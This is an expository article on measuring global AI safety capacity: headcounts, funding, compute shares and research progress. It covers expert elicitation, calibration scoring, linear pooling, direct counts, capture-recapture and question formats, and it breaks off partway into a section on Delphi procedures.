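# Measuring AI safety capacity by calibrated expert elicitation

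## AI safety capacity and the problem of estimating the present

AI safety capacity means the people and money that the world currently devotes to preventing AI accidents, misuse and loss of human control, and the progress of research toward that goal. Nobody publishes a reliable figure for any of these, so governments, funders and journalists who want one tend to ask people who might know. The accuracy of the resulting estimate depends a great deal on how they ask.

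Expert elicitation is a formal way to ask experts for estimates. An analyst writes precise questions, trains the experts to express their uncertainty as probabilities, interviews them, and then documents and combines their answers. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the practice to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which first tried to standardize it in 1975 and found that its experts disagreed widely. This raised two problems that the field has worked on ever since: how to tell whether an expert's estimates are good, and how to combine estimates that differ. The methods have spread to volcanology, public health, ecology and investment banking.

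Policy proposals in AI safety have begun to depend on such numbers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set minimum shares of computing power ("compute") that AI companies must devote to safety research. A 10% minimum would force a company that now devotes 3% to more than triple its share, but would require no change from one that devotes 12%. Gan's own model compares taking extra safety compute from customer service with taking it from research on stronger models. The model takes the division of a company's compute as an input, so anyone applying it to a real company must find or estimate that division.

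Elicited answers about the present are already important evidence on a related question. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model could easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic based its judgment primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff.

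### People, money and progress

The unit for people is the full-time equivalent (FTE), one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers make one FTE. Most small research institutes list their staff on their websites, where an outsider can count them. The large AI companies do not report how many of their employees work on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, had to use "a rough estimate" of the companies' staffing, and suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

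Spending on safety is even harder to estimate, because companies don't report it separately in their accounts. They include salaries, chips and electricity for safety work in research and development or in the cost of running the product. Anthropic disclosed more than most in September 2026, when it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how it allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. That figure is useful, but it covers one company for about a week and leaves out salaries. Nobody can convert it into dollars without knowing the total spent on that compute.

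Progress in AI safety has no agreed unit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics on AI, reports that nobody collects uniform data that would show whether AI systems are becoming fairer, more private or easier to explain from year to year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead uses a panel of experts to grade nine AI companies from A+ to F. For "existential safety", meaning preparedness for catastrophic loss of control, the top three companies received D+, D+ and D, and the other six received an F. These grades rank the companies, but a D+ doesn't show how much of the problem remains unsolved, or how big a step a rise to C– would be. The grades also depend on who sits on the panel and what the companies choose to reveal. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), notes that several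 of the reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI, and that four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey.

### How far the definition moves the answer

Even a leaked staff list would not settle how much safety capacity a company has, because the total depends on which work counts as safety and how part-time work is counted. Suppose a company has 40 people who do safety research full time, 60 engineers who spend a quarter of their time on it, and 50 people who train the company's model to refuse harmful requests. Counting only the dedicated researchers gives 40. Adding the engineers' time brings the total to 55 FTEs, and adding the refusal trainers brings it to 105. Counting everyone in the three groups, regardless of hours, gives 150. The largest count is almost four times the smallest, even though all four are based on the same complete information about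 the company.

Refusal training is hard to classify. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is safer in the ordinary sense, but it is also easier to sell without a scandal, and the company would probably pay for the work even if no one there had heard of AI safety. Whether to count it depends on the purpose of the estimate. An analyst estimating how much effort goes into keeping future, more capable systems under control will probably leave most of it out, while one estimating what companies spend on preventing harm today should include it.

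Real counts have the same problem. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which put the field at about 400 FTEs in 2022, includes organizations that focus on safety or make a "significant contribution" to it. A reader replied that dozens of organizations doing at least some safety work were missing. Part of the gap arose because the author had never come across the organizations the reader named. But "at least some" is also a lower threshold than "significant", so a more thorough search would not close the gap completely.

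Estimates of the share of compute devoted to safety also depend on the choice of denominator and on what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, and illustrates the idea with an invented company. The company uses 64% of its compute for research that improves capabilities, 4% for research that does not, and 4% for safeguard classifiers, which are automated monitors that watch for misuse. The non-capabilities research is 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute (4 out of 68). Adding the classifiers doubles the share of all compute to 8%. Classifiers also use substantial compute in practice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports overhead that could reasonably count as either safety work or part of running the service.

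A definition can also be biased on purpose. Dean and Larsen want to slow the growth of capabilities, so they class any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundaries too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and would much rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let a company pass off capabilities work as something else. This bias is sensible if the aim is to stop cheating, but it makes the share of work left over a poor measure of safety research. That share excludes all the safety work that also makes models better, and may include work unrelated to safety, such as the "narrow product development" that Westover and Sheffield put there.

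### Estimates of the present and the future

An estimate of how many FTEs a company devotes to safety today, made before anyone has measured it, is a nowcast, while an estimate of the same number for December 2027 is a forecast. The answer to a nowcast already exists, so an expert who gets it wrong either lacked information or judged it poorly. A forecaster can have perfect information about today and still be wrong, because a chief executive might later change the company's plans. Colson and Cooke relay a warning that predictive expertise may not exist at all where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour, and next year's safety hiring depends on the decisions of rather few people.

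Elicitation studies also distinguish target questions from seed questions. A target question is one whose answer the analyst wants to learn. A seed question comes from the same field, but the analyst already knows the answer, or soon will, and the expert does not. The analyst uses seed questions to score the experts before relying on their answers to the target questions.

Colson and Cooke describe a study of the North American Great Lakes that used both. The researchers wanted to know what invasive species carried in by ships had cost the region. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about 2006, such as the weight of fish landed commercially and the number of days people spent angling. U.S. government agencies published the true figures in annual reports soon after the experts answered. The 41 target questions asked for the same quantities in 2025, and for what the values would have been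 in 2006 and 2025 if ships had never brought the species in. So a single panel produced nowcasts that the reports settled, forecasts that could in principle be settled in 2025, and counterfactual estimates.

For AI safety capacity it helps to sort present quantities by what could ever settle them.

Some figures already exist or are being prepared and will be published within weeks or months, so experts can estimate them now and check their answers then. Anthropic released its compute share for July on 17 September, so an outsider who guessed it in August could have compared the guess with the company's own estimate a few weeks later. There are few such figures at present. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would create a steady supply.

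Companies' safety headcounts are unaudited, but an auditor with access and a clear definition could work them out from payroll records and what managers know. Compute may be even easier to audit. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators who would monitor figures like these. An audit would still leave some doubt. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not be reliable if companies had a reason to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

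Some aspects of AI safety capacity can never be fully observed. No one can measure how much safety research would have happened this year without AI tools, because researchers did use them. Nor can anyone measure exactly how much closer a year's research has brought the field to controlling very capable systems. Test results and papers provide some evidence, but deciding how much they add up to requires judgment.

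Colson and Cooke cite a rule of thumb that expert judgment is best suited to quantities that are measurable in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. It is unnecessary for the speed of light, which physicists can measure, and no use for the behaviour of a god, on which there are no relevant measurements. By this rule, an unaudited headcount is a good target for expert judgment. Research progress is a weaker one, because people have not agreed on how it would be measured.

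### Two experts and one headcount

An analyst with no access to the imaginary company's payroll asks two experts how many FTEs the company devotes to safety research, counting part-time work by the hour and leaving out refusal training. The true answer is 55, which neither expert knows.

Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the headcount. For each quantile, the expert thinks the headcount has the stated probability of being below that value. Expert A's quantiles are 40, 60 and 90, so A sees a 5% chance that the headcount is below 40, a 50% chance that it is below 60, and a 5% chance that it is above 90. Expert B's quantiles are 30, 90 and 300.

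An expert is well calibrated if the truth falls within their stated ranges as often as their stated probabilities imply. One question cannot test this, because even a perfectly calibrated expert's 90% range should miss one time in ten. Ten questions begin to give a meaningful test. Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert will miss three or more out of ten about 7% of the time, four or more about 1%, and five or more about 0.2%. An expert who misses five is either extraordinarily unlucky or overconfident.

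An expert can also be well calibrated but of little help because their ranges are too wide. B's range, which runs from a small team to a large department, has low informativeness. The analyst learns more from a narrower range, provided the expert is also calibrated.

Scoring the two qualities together takes some care, because experts may adapt to the score. If the analyst rewards them only for catching the truth, the best answer is "between zero and a million". Rewarding narrowness alone invites false precision. A proper scoring rule is one under which experts get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. A simple one for a 90% range charges one penalty point for every unit of width, plus 20 points for every unit by which the truth falls outside. Suppose A considers raising the upper limit by one person. That costs one point for certain, and saves 20 points if the headcount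 turns out to be higher. The change pays only while A thinks the chance of a higher headcount is more than one in twenty, so A does best to stop exactly at the 95% quantile. The lower limit works the same way. (The Classical Model, Roger Cooke's method for weighting experts by their answers to seed questions, uses a different score that has this property over large sets of questions.)

| Expert | 5% | 50% | 95% | Penalty if the truth is 55 | Penalty if the truth is 105 |
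|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 90 | 50 | 350 |
| B | 30 | 90 | 300 | 270 | 270 |

A scores much better than B against the true figure of 55. But suppose the analyst checks the answers against a staff list that includes the 50 refusal trainers. The "truth" is now 105, A is penalized for missing by 15 people, and B looks like the better expert. A correctly answered the question the analyst asked, and scores worse only because the staff list uses a different definition.

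The analyst will usually want to combine the two distributions into one. A linear pool does this by taking their weighted average. A gives a 5% chance that the headcount is above 90 and B gives 50%, so a pool with equal weights gives 27.5%. If the analyst trusts A more and gives A a weight of 80% and B 20%, the pooled probability drops to 14%.

The pool averages probabilities rather than headcounts. The two upper limits average 195, but the equally weighted pool gives a 5% chance that the headcount exceeds about 277, assuming B spreads probability evenly between 90 and 300 and A gives almost none to numbers that high. Pooling therefore gives more weight to B's concern about a very large team than averaging the limits would.

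### What the analyst has to decide

Before doing any of this arithmetic, the analyst has to specify in the question what counts as safety work, whose hours to include, and what date the estimate is for. The analyst also has to choose the form of the answer, since a single best guess would have hidden the difference between A's confidence and B's doubt.

The next decision is how much weight to give each expert. Equal weights are simple and avoid offending anyone, but in the example they give a headcount above 90 nearly twice the probability that weights favouring A do. Favouring A needs a justification, such as A's record on seed questions. Seniority or reputation might also justify it, if they turned out to correlate with accuracy.

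How the analyst can check an estimate depends on the quantity. For a compute share that a company will publish next month, the analyst can wait. An auditor could check a headcount if the company let them in. The true answer for research progress will never be revealed, so the analyst needs other grounds for believing the estimate, perhaps that the same experts did well on questions with known answers. That assumes their skill carries over from those questions to this one, as the Great Lakes researchers had to assume when they went from counting fish to imagining the lakes without invasive species.

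## Direct counts of people, papers and money

Before consulting experts, an analyst can add up what is already public. Safety institutes list their staff, conferences publish authors' names, and many funders publish their grants. Several people have shared spreadsheets of these counts, so readers could check the entries they knew about and raise objections. The objections are almost as useful as the totals because they show where public data is missing and someone has to use judgment.

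### A headcount built from team pages

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, starts from a list of organizations. McAleese found them with web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up the results, and then visited their websites. For each organization, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and the names on its published research, and then estimated the number of FTEs. McAleese calls this last step "an intuitive guess". The headcount is therefore already a kind of expert elicitation, in which one expert answered more than a hundred questions without giving quantiles.

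The guesses add up to 604 FTEs at 67 active organizations doing technical research, and about 500 more at 49 organizations working on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 McAleese estimated 300 and 100 for the two groups, so the published total nearly tripled in three years. McAleese's older model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the new count. The forecast's apparent accuracy depends on how thoroughly McAleese searched for organizations, because the new count comes from McAleese's own longer list. A less thorough search in 2025 would have made the forecast look better.

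Readers found both overcounts and undercounts. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, was listed twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Another published version of the analysis still has both entries, and a technical total of 620. McAleese listed 30 people at Google DeepMind, but a reader thought its safety team had "40+". McAleese put the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley at 10, but a researcher there estimated 18.

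McAleese put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, at 25 FTEs. A member of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of its work bore on the governance of very advanced AI, which would make about six. In the discussion of McAleese's earlier count, the 2022 *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a reader checked five names on the centre's website and found one whom McAleese had already counted at a neighbouring institute and another who didn't seem to work on safety. That discussion arrived at five as a conservative estimate. The centre's safety staff therefore appears to have grown fivefold between the two counts, but almost all of that growth disappears if the later figure is corrected to six.

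The Berkeley researcher also objected more generally that McAleese had counted the people who work at AI safety organizations rather than the people who work on AI safety. Plenty of academics do safety research without calling it that, and many Chinese groups were missing even though some of them do use the label. McAleese agreed. Someone who thinks of themselves as a language-model researcher and spends half the week on benchmarks and half on alignment methods doesn't appear in the spreadsheet.

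### The revised past

One reader noticed that McAleese's 2025 analysis had raised the figures for earlier years. The 2022 estimate for 2016 was below 50 technical researchers, and the 2025 estimate for the same year was above 100. The reader suggested that each update to the list adds some "new" people who had already been doing this work for years. If so, the current figure must also be missing people. Going by the size of past revisions, the reader thought McAleese might be undercounting by 50 to 100%, which would put the true technical total between 900 and 1,200.

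The argument is clever, but McAleese's reply removes much of its support. The new list includes more organizations, but McAleese also changed how past headcounts are estimated. The old model assumed that an organization starts with one FTE and grows steadily to its present size, while the new one assumes that it has always had its present size. For an organization that opened in 2015 and has 10 people today, the old model gives two people in 2016 and the new one gives 10, a fivefold increase that doesn't come from finding researchers missed in the earlier count. The new model also gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in every year since its founding in 2010. Another reader, who remembered the field in 2015, thought that at most 30 people worldwide were then doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese's chart showed about 50, which McAleese accepted was too high.

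Running both lists through the same model of past staffing would show how many people the old list missed, because the remaining difference would come from the lists themselves. Until someone does this, the range of 50 to 100% is a guess. Some undercount still seems likely, because the old list left out organizations and gave low figures for Berkeley and Google DeepMind, and neither problem depends on the model.

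The change also affects the growth rate, because if the figures for the early years are too high, growth since then looks too slow. McAleese's fitted curve rises by 21% a year, while growth from 300 technical FTEs in 2022 to 604 in 2025 is about 26% a year. The second rate is also flawed, because part of that rise came from a longer list.

### Safety staff inside the AI companies

McAleese's table lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, three of the companies that build the most capable models. The total of 85 is about 14% of all technical FTEs in the table. A reader found the numbers surprisingly small. McAleese had estimated them from the companies' research agendas and publications, counting only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). McAleese conceded that this method could miss many staff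 who work on safety some of the time.

Olson's March 2026 estimate is far higher. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarizes Olson's column, Olson estimated that roughly 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, and notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" might cover anything from alignment research to content moderation and policy.

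The estimates for OpenAI are 15 and about 200. Six months of hiring can't explain a gap that large, and most of it probably comes from differences in what each author counted. Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would change the entries for only a handful of companies but raise the technical total by nearly half, from 604 to 892.

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies directly about their safety staff. It gave examples of technical safety research, told companies to separate product safety from longer-term research, and requested the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers on each team. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects but gave no numbers. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving their sizes, and the published table has no answer from Google DeepMind. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number, reporting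 "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

Even complete answers would not have shown how much time people spend on safety. The survey told companies to count each person once, under their main team. This prevents double counting, but an engineer who spends a quarter of their time on safety is counted as either a whole person or nobody.

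Publications give an indirect measure of how much of a company's research is about safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* describes a method that collects the titles and dates of each company's research output and uses a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate the probability that each title is about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then rounds the safety probability to yes or no and fits a curve over time for each company. Rounding loses information, because ten titles that each have a 60% chance of being about safety count as ten safety publications, when the expected number is six. The companies also publish in different ways. The DeepMind data come from an index of papers, while the OpenAI and Anthropic data come from posts on the companies' websites, which their marketing departments presumably influence. The analysis includes a warning against reading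 much into the comparison between companies, and treats the DeepMind share as the better guide to how researchers there spend their time.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

Counting papers across the whole field does not require a complete list of organizations. In 2026 one tracking project used a language model to classify the papers accepted since 2019 at the three largest machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), because a team of volunteers and researchers would have needed months to read them all. Based on titles and abstracts, the model classed 2,328 of 55,794 papers as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

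The project then searched the full text of the safety papers for the names of known safety organizations, training programs and funders. A model checked whether each name was an author's affiliation, a credit in the acknowledgments or a passing mention. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the project could retrieve, 150 (16%) had a confirmed link to at least one of these organizations, programs or funders, compared with five of nine papers in 2019.

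The data don't support the conclusion that a count based on organizations finds only a sixth of the field and that the true number of technical FTEs is closer to 3,800. The 16% figure is a minimum, because the search used a fixed list of names and looked only at the first page and the start of the acknowledgments. Safety organizations also publish a lot of their work as blog posts, reports and preprints that never appear at a conference. For example, Redwood Research, one of the organizations on McAleese's list, works mainly on AI control, which means methods for keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. The tracker found only nine papers on that subject in eight years.

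The larger problem is that nobody knows how much work goes into a paper. The 804 papers from 2026 with no confirmed link would add up to 402 FTEs if each took half a person-year, or 1,608 if each took two person-years spread over several authors. Both workloads are invented, but neither seems absurd.

The tracker shows that organizations are becoming a worse guide to growth. Between 2019 and 2026, papers linked to the tracked organizations and funders increased thirtyfold, while safety papers as a whole increased about a hundredfold. Anyone who followed only the organizations would have missed most of the increase in conference papers, though it is unclear how many working hours that increase represents.

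Training programs don't fit neatly into either method. MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, has 20 FTEs in McAleese's table, yet the tracker credits it with leading 48 papers, more than any other organization. Its fellows presumably wrote many of these, and the tracker credits a program even if it appears only in the acknowledgments. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish an AI safety fellowship in 2026. If each spent three months on it full time, that would be 500 to 625 FTEs, about as many as McAleese's technical count for 2025. The count could therefore double, depending on whether its definition includes people who are still learning.

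### Money from funders

Grants are better documented than working hours. As of 1 November, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a public funding platform, listed figures for 13 funders. In total, these funders gave about $566 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The evidence for the 2026 figure varies widely by funder.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
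|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | A staff member's post about all catastrophic risks, not only AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | An estimate from announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target in hiring materials, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | A job posting |
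| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own expectation for its first round |
| Six smaller funders | $32M | $93M | A mixture |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of each total. It gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. Its public database is the best single source on AI safety funding, but its totals change. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for one of Coefficient's two relevant funds fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because somebody changed the dates or categories of some grants. A $160 million grant Coefficient announced in July 2026 wasn't in the database. For 2025, Coefficient said it had committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, while its database showed $324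 million for its whole AI fund.

By that date, Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the training organization BlueDot Impact and Manifund had published about $366 million in grants for 2026, a fifth of the expected $1.85 billion. Some of the rest will appear later, and some funders never publish lists. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a heading that also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By November it still hadn't named the recipients.

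Plans are an unreliable basis for a total, even when the planner controls the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round, but it recommended $63 million. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no yearly figures, and the bulletin's 2026 forecast for it is $40 million, based on private communications. Manifund also runs a grants database called Trace, which estimates $25 million for the same fund and year. Trace describes such entries as best guesses, and an AI assigned most of its topic labels for grants.

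Some money also appears more than once. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year, $25.6 million grant in 2025, and BlueDot began making grants on a large scale in 2026, so adding both rows may count some of the same dollars twice. Another overlap is the around $2 million that the Long-Term Future Fund put into Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks that such overlaps don't change the big picture, which seems right because Coefficient dominates the total. They matter more for estimates of what the smaller funders add.

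Multi-year grants are also difficult to count by year, because a commitment made in one year pays for work in several. Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research is worth more than $70 million over two years. Counting it all in 2026 overstates the funding available to researchers that year and understates it for 2027.

Safety funders also give money to causes other than AI safety. Sorted by subject, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations include about $29 million for AI out of $34 million. Most of the rest is for biosecurity and various smaller causes.

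The growth is real despite these problems. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to the field and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million. In 2025, Coefficient's main AI fund alone gave seven times what Open Philanthropy had given in 2023, and none of the problems above distorts the figures by anything close to a factor of seven.

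### Government budgets and company spending

Government money is harder to place in a particular year. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, but an outsider could not tell from that figure how much would go to research, policy or salaries in any given year. Public and private money also mix. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million program of safety research for 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million at the UK AI Security Institute, has backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences. Adding government totals to philanthropic totals would count some of this money twice.

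AI companies announce what they give to others. In October 2026, for example, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. But companies don't disclose what they spend on their own safety teams, and the closest thing to a disclosure is still Anthropic's compute share for one week of July. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public, which is a step toward regular financial reporting, but US accounting rules won't require it to list safety spending separately.

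An earlier overview of AI safety funding estimated companies' safety spending from the size of their teams. It guessed how many people worked on safety at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller company, multiplied each number by a typical salary at that company, and doubled the result to cover offices, benefits, computing and other expenses. The total was $32 million a year, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. The doubling was based on the tax returns of two nonprofits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times wages.

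The same calculation with Olson's 373 people and a salary of $300,000, roughly what the overview used, gives $224 million. Replacing the factor of two with the two nonprofits' own ratios gives a range of $179 million to $369 million. The true figure could well be even higher, because those ratios include only a nonprofit's computing bill, and a safety researcher at a frontier company can use far more compute. If so, the companies' spending could rival that of all the philanthropic funders except Coefficient. The funders' totals don't include any of this spending.

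### Estimating how many people the lists miss

Counts include only what somebody found. Capture-recapture can estimate what they missed. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, tag them, put them back, and later make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists do the same with lists of patients.

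Here is an invented example for AI safety. One list, from team pages, has 400 names. Another, from the authors of safety papers, has 300, and 150 people are on both. Half of the authors are therefore on the first list, which suggests that the first list contains half of everybody, so the field has 800 people. In general:

estimated total = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) ÷ number of people on both

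The two lists together contain 550 different people (400 + 300 − 150), so the estimate implies that 250 people are on neither.

This works only if being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. In a field where people go to the same conferences, live in the same few cities and get money from the same funders, it almost certainly does. Suppose that the field really has 1,000 people, of whom 500 are well connected and 500 are not:

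| Group | People | On list 1 | On list 2 | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected | 500 | 300 | 225 | 135 |
| Poorly connected | 500 | 100 | 75 | 15 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 150 |

The totals in the bottom row are the same as in the first example, so an analyst who sees only the lists will again estimate 800 people and miss 200. Well-connected people appear on both lists so often that the lists look more complete than they are. If the analyst could tell the two groups apart, the formula would give the correct figure of 500 for each (300 × 225 ÷ 135 and 100 × 75 ÷ 15).

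Splitting the names by country or by type of employer might help for this reason. But the estimate would still leave out people who have no chance of being on either list, such as an engineer who never publishes and whose employer has no team page.

Other mistakes raise the estimate. If the analyst fails to notice that 30 of the 150 shared names are the same people under different spellings, the overlap falls to 120 and the estimate rises to 1,000. That matches the true size of the invented field only because two errors cancel. The estimate would also be too high if people on one list were less likely to be on the other, as with a list of company staff and a list of university researchers.

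The method might work better for organizations than for people, because organizations are fewer and their names are easier to match. Someone could compare McAleese's list with another compiled independently. The result would still be a number of organizations or people, and converting it to FTEs requires knowing how they spend their time.

### What experts have to supply

Experts can help fill the gaps in these counts by answering narrower questions than "How many people work on AI safety?" A manager at an AI company may have a good idea what share of the engineers' time goes to safety, and a former employee may be freer to talk about it. Academics can estimate how many months of work went into their last few papers, which would help considerably in determining whether those 804 papers represent 400 FTEs or 1,600. Grantmakers know roughly how much of a mixed budget is for AI. Experts should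 give each answer as a range, because the analyst will multiply it by a count and needs to know how far off the product could be.

New counts can still serve as seed questions, or as a later check on the experts' answers. But an expert who has read that the field has 1,100 FTEs may repeat that number or raise it slightly, so similar answers from several experts who have read it are not independent confirmations.

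An analyst would naturally ask well-connected experts, who are already on all the lists and mostly know one another. They can say a lot about how their colleagues spend their time. But to estimate how many people the lists miss, the analyst would do better to include some experts outside those circles, such as researchers at Chinese institutes and academics who have written safety papers without calling them that.

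## How the wording and format of a question change the answer

An expert who gives a range for a headcount will probably make it too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, note that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time. They asked technology professionals and University of California, San Diego students about both the technology industry and the university, so they could compare each group's answers on a familiar and an unfamiliar topic. The experts' ranges were better centred on the true value but also narrower, so they contained it about as often as the novices' ranges did. Recruiting more knowledgeable people therefore makes the ranges more informative but doesn't fix the overconfidence, though changing the question can help a little.

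### Asking for a range

Asking for the two ends of a range separately can make the range better calibrated. An analyst can get an 80% range with one question, by having the expert complete "I am 80% sure that the number is between __ and __," or with two, by asking for a number that the expert is 90% sure is too low and another that the expert is 90% sure is too high. Both formats ask for a range with an 80% chance of containing the truth, but in an experiment by Soll and Klayman (2004), the ranges contained the truth 39% of the time with the single question and 57% of the time with the two separate questions.

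Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, relay Soll and Klayman's explanation that people draw on more evidence when they produce each limit separately. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) similarly found that ranges were wider when some people gave only the lower limit and others only the upper than when the same people gave both. For a headcount, this suggests asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles in separate questions. But 57% is still far below 80%, so the analyst should expect the ranges to remain too narrow.

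Another format divides all the possible answers into bins. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) asked people about the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month later and had them spread their probability over nine bins, from below 40°F to above 110°F. This gave better calibration than asking for limits. The format suits temperatures because everyone knows roughly what is possible. With a headcount, the bins might suggest an answer. An expert whose top bin is "above 100" will probably think of a smaller team than one whose top bin is "above 1,000".

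The four-step question lets experts choose their own level of confidence. They give the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best estimate, and then say how likely the truth is to lie between the first two. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies of question format. In two of them, groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts estimated rates of infectious disease, and in the third, 34 ecologists and biologists estimated populations of marine invertebrates. Overall, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which the researchers consider much better than in earlier work. The earlier work involved different people and questions, so the direct comparison of formats in two of the three studies is more informative. In those two, the four-step question reduced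 overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more than a question with a fixed confidence level. The 95% confidence interval is 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable.

The four-step question also creates extra work for the analyst, who may have to convert the expert's range to a different confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a range of 40 to 70, a best estimate of 55 and a confidence of 60%, and the analyst needs a 90% range. Multiplying the distance from the best estimate to each end by 1.5 (90 ÷ 60) gives about 33 to 78. But if the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the correct factor is nearly 2, and the range becomes about 26 to 84. The expert hasn't endorsed either result, so the analyst should show them the converted range and ask whether they believe it.

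The confidence level a question asks for also matters. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right, and their 50% ranges were too wide. An analyst who cares only about the middle of the distribution might therefore ask for a 70% range, but one who wants to know whether the field could be three times larger than it looks has to ask about the extremes, where people are most overconfident.

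The order of the questions seems to matter much less. Designers of elicitation procedures usually ask for the limits first, because an expert who starts with a best estimate may not move far enough from it. Mandel and colleagues tested this in three online experiments with 550 participants, some of whom gave their best estimate first and some last. The order made no significant difference in eight of nine tests of accuracy, and it didn't affect calibration. The participants weren't chosen for their expertise, and every answer was a percentage. Order could still matter for a headcount, which has no upper limit, but the experiments give no reason to expect a large effect.

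### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

An analyst who consults several experts has to decide whether they should see or discuss each other's answers before settling on their own. The three best-known procedures differ in how much contact they allow and how they treat any remaining disagreement.

In a Delphi study, each expert answers alone. The organizer then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, usually without names, and the experts answer again. They may repeat this several times, and they never have to meet. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one, and for the famous one to change their answer. But experts who communicate only through written summaries are slow to discover that they have understood a question differently.

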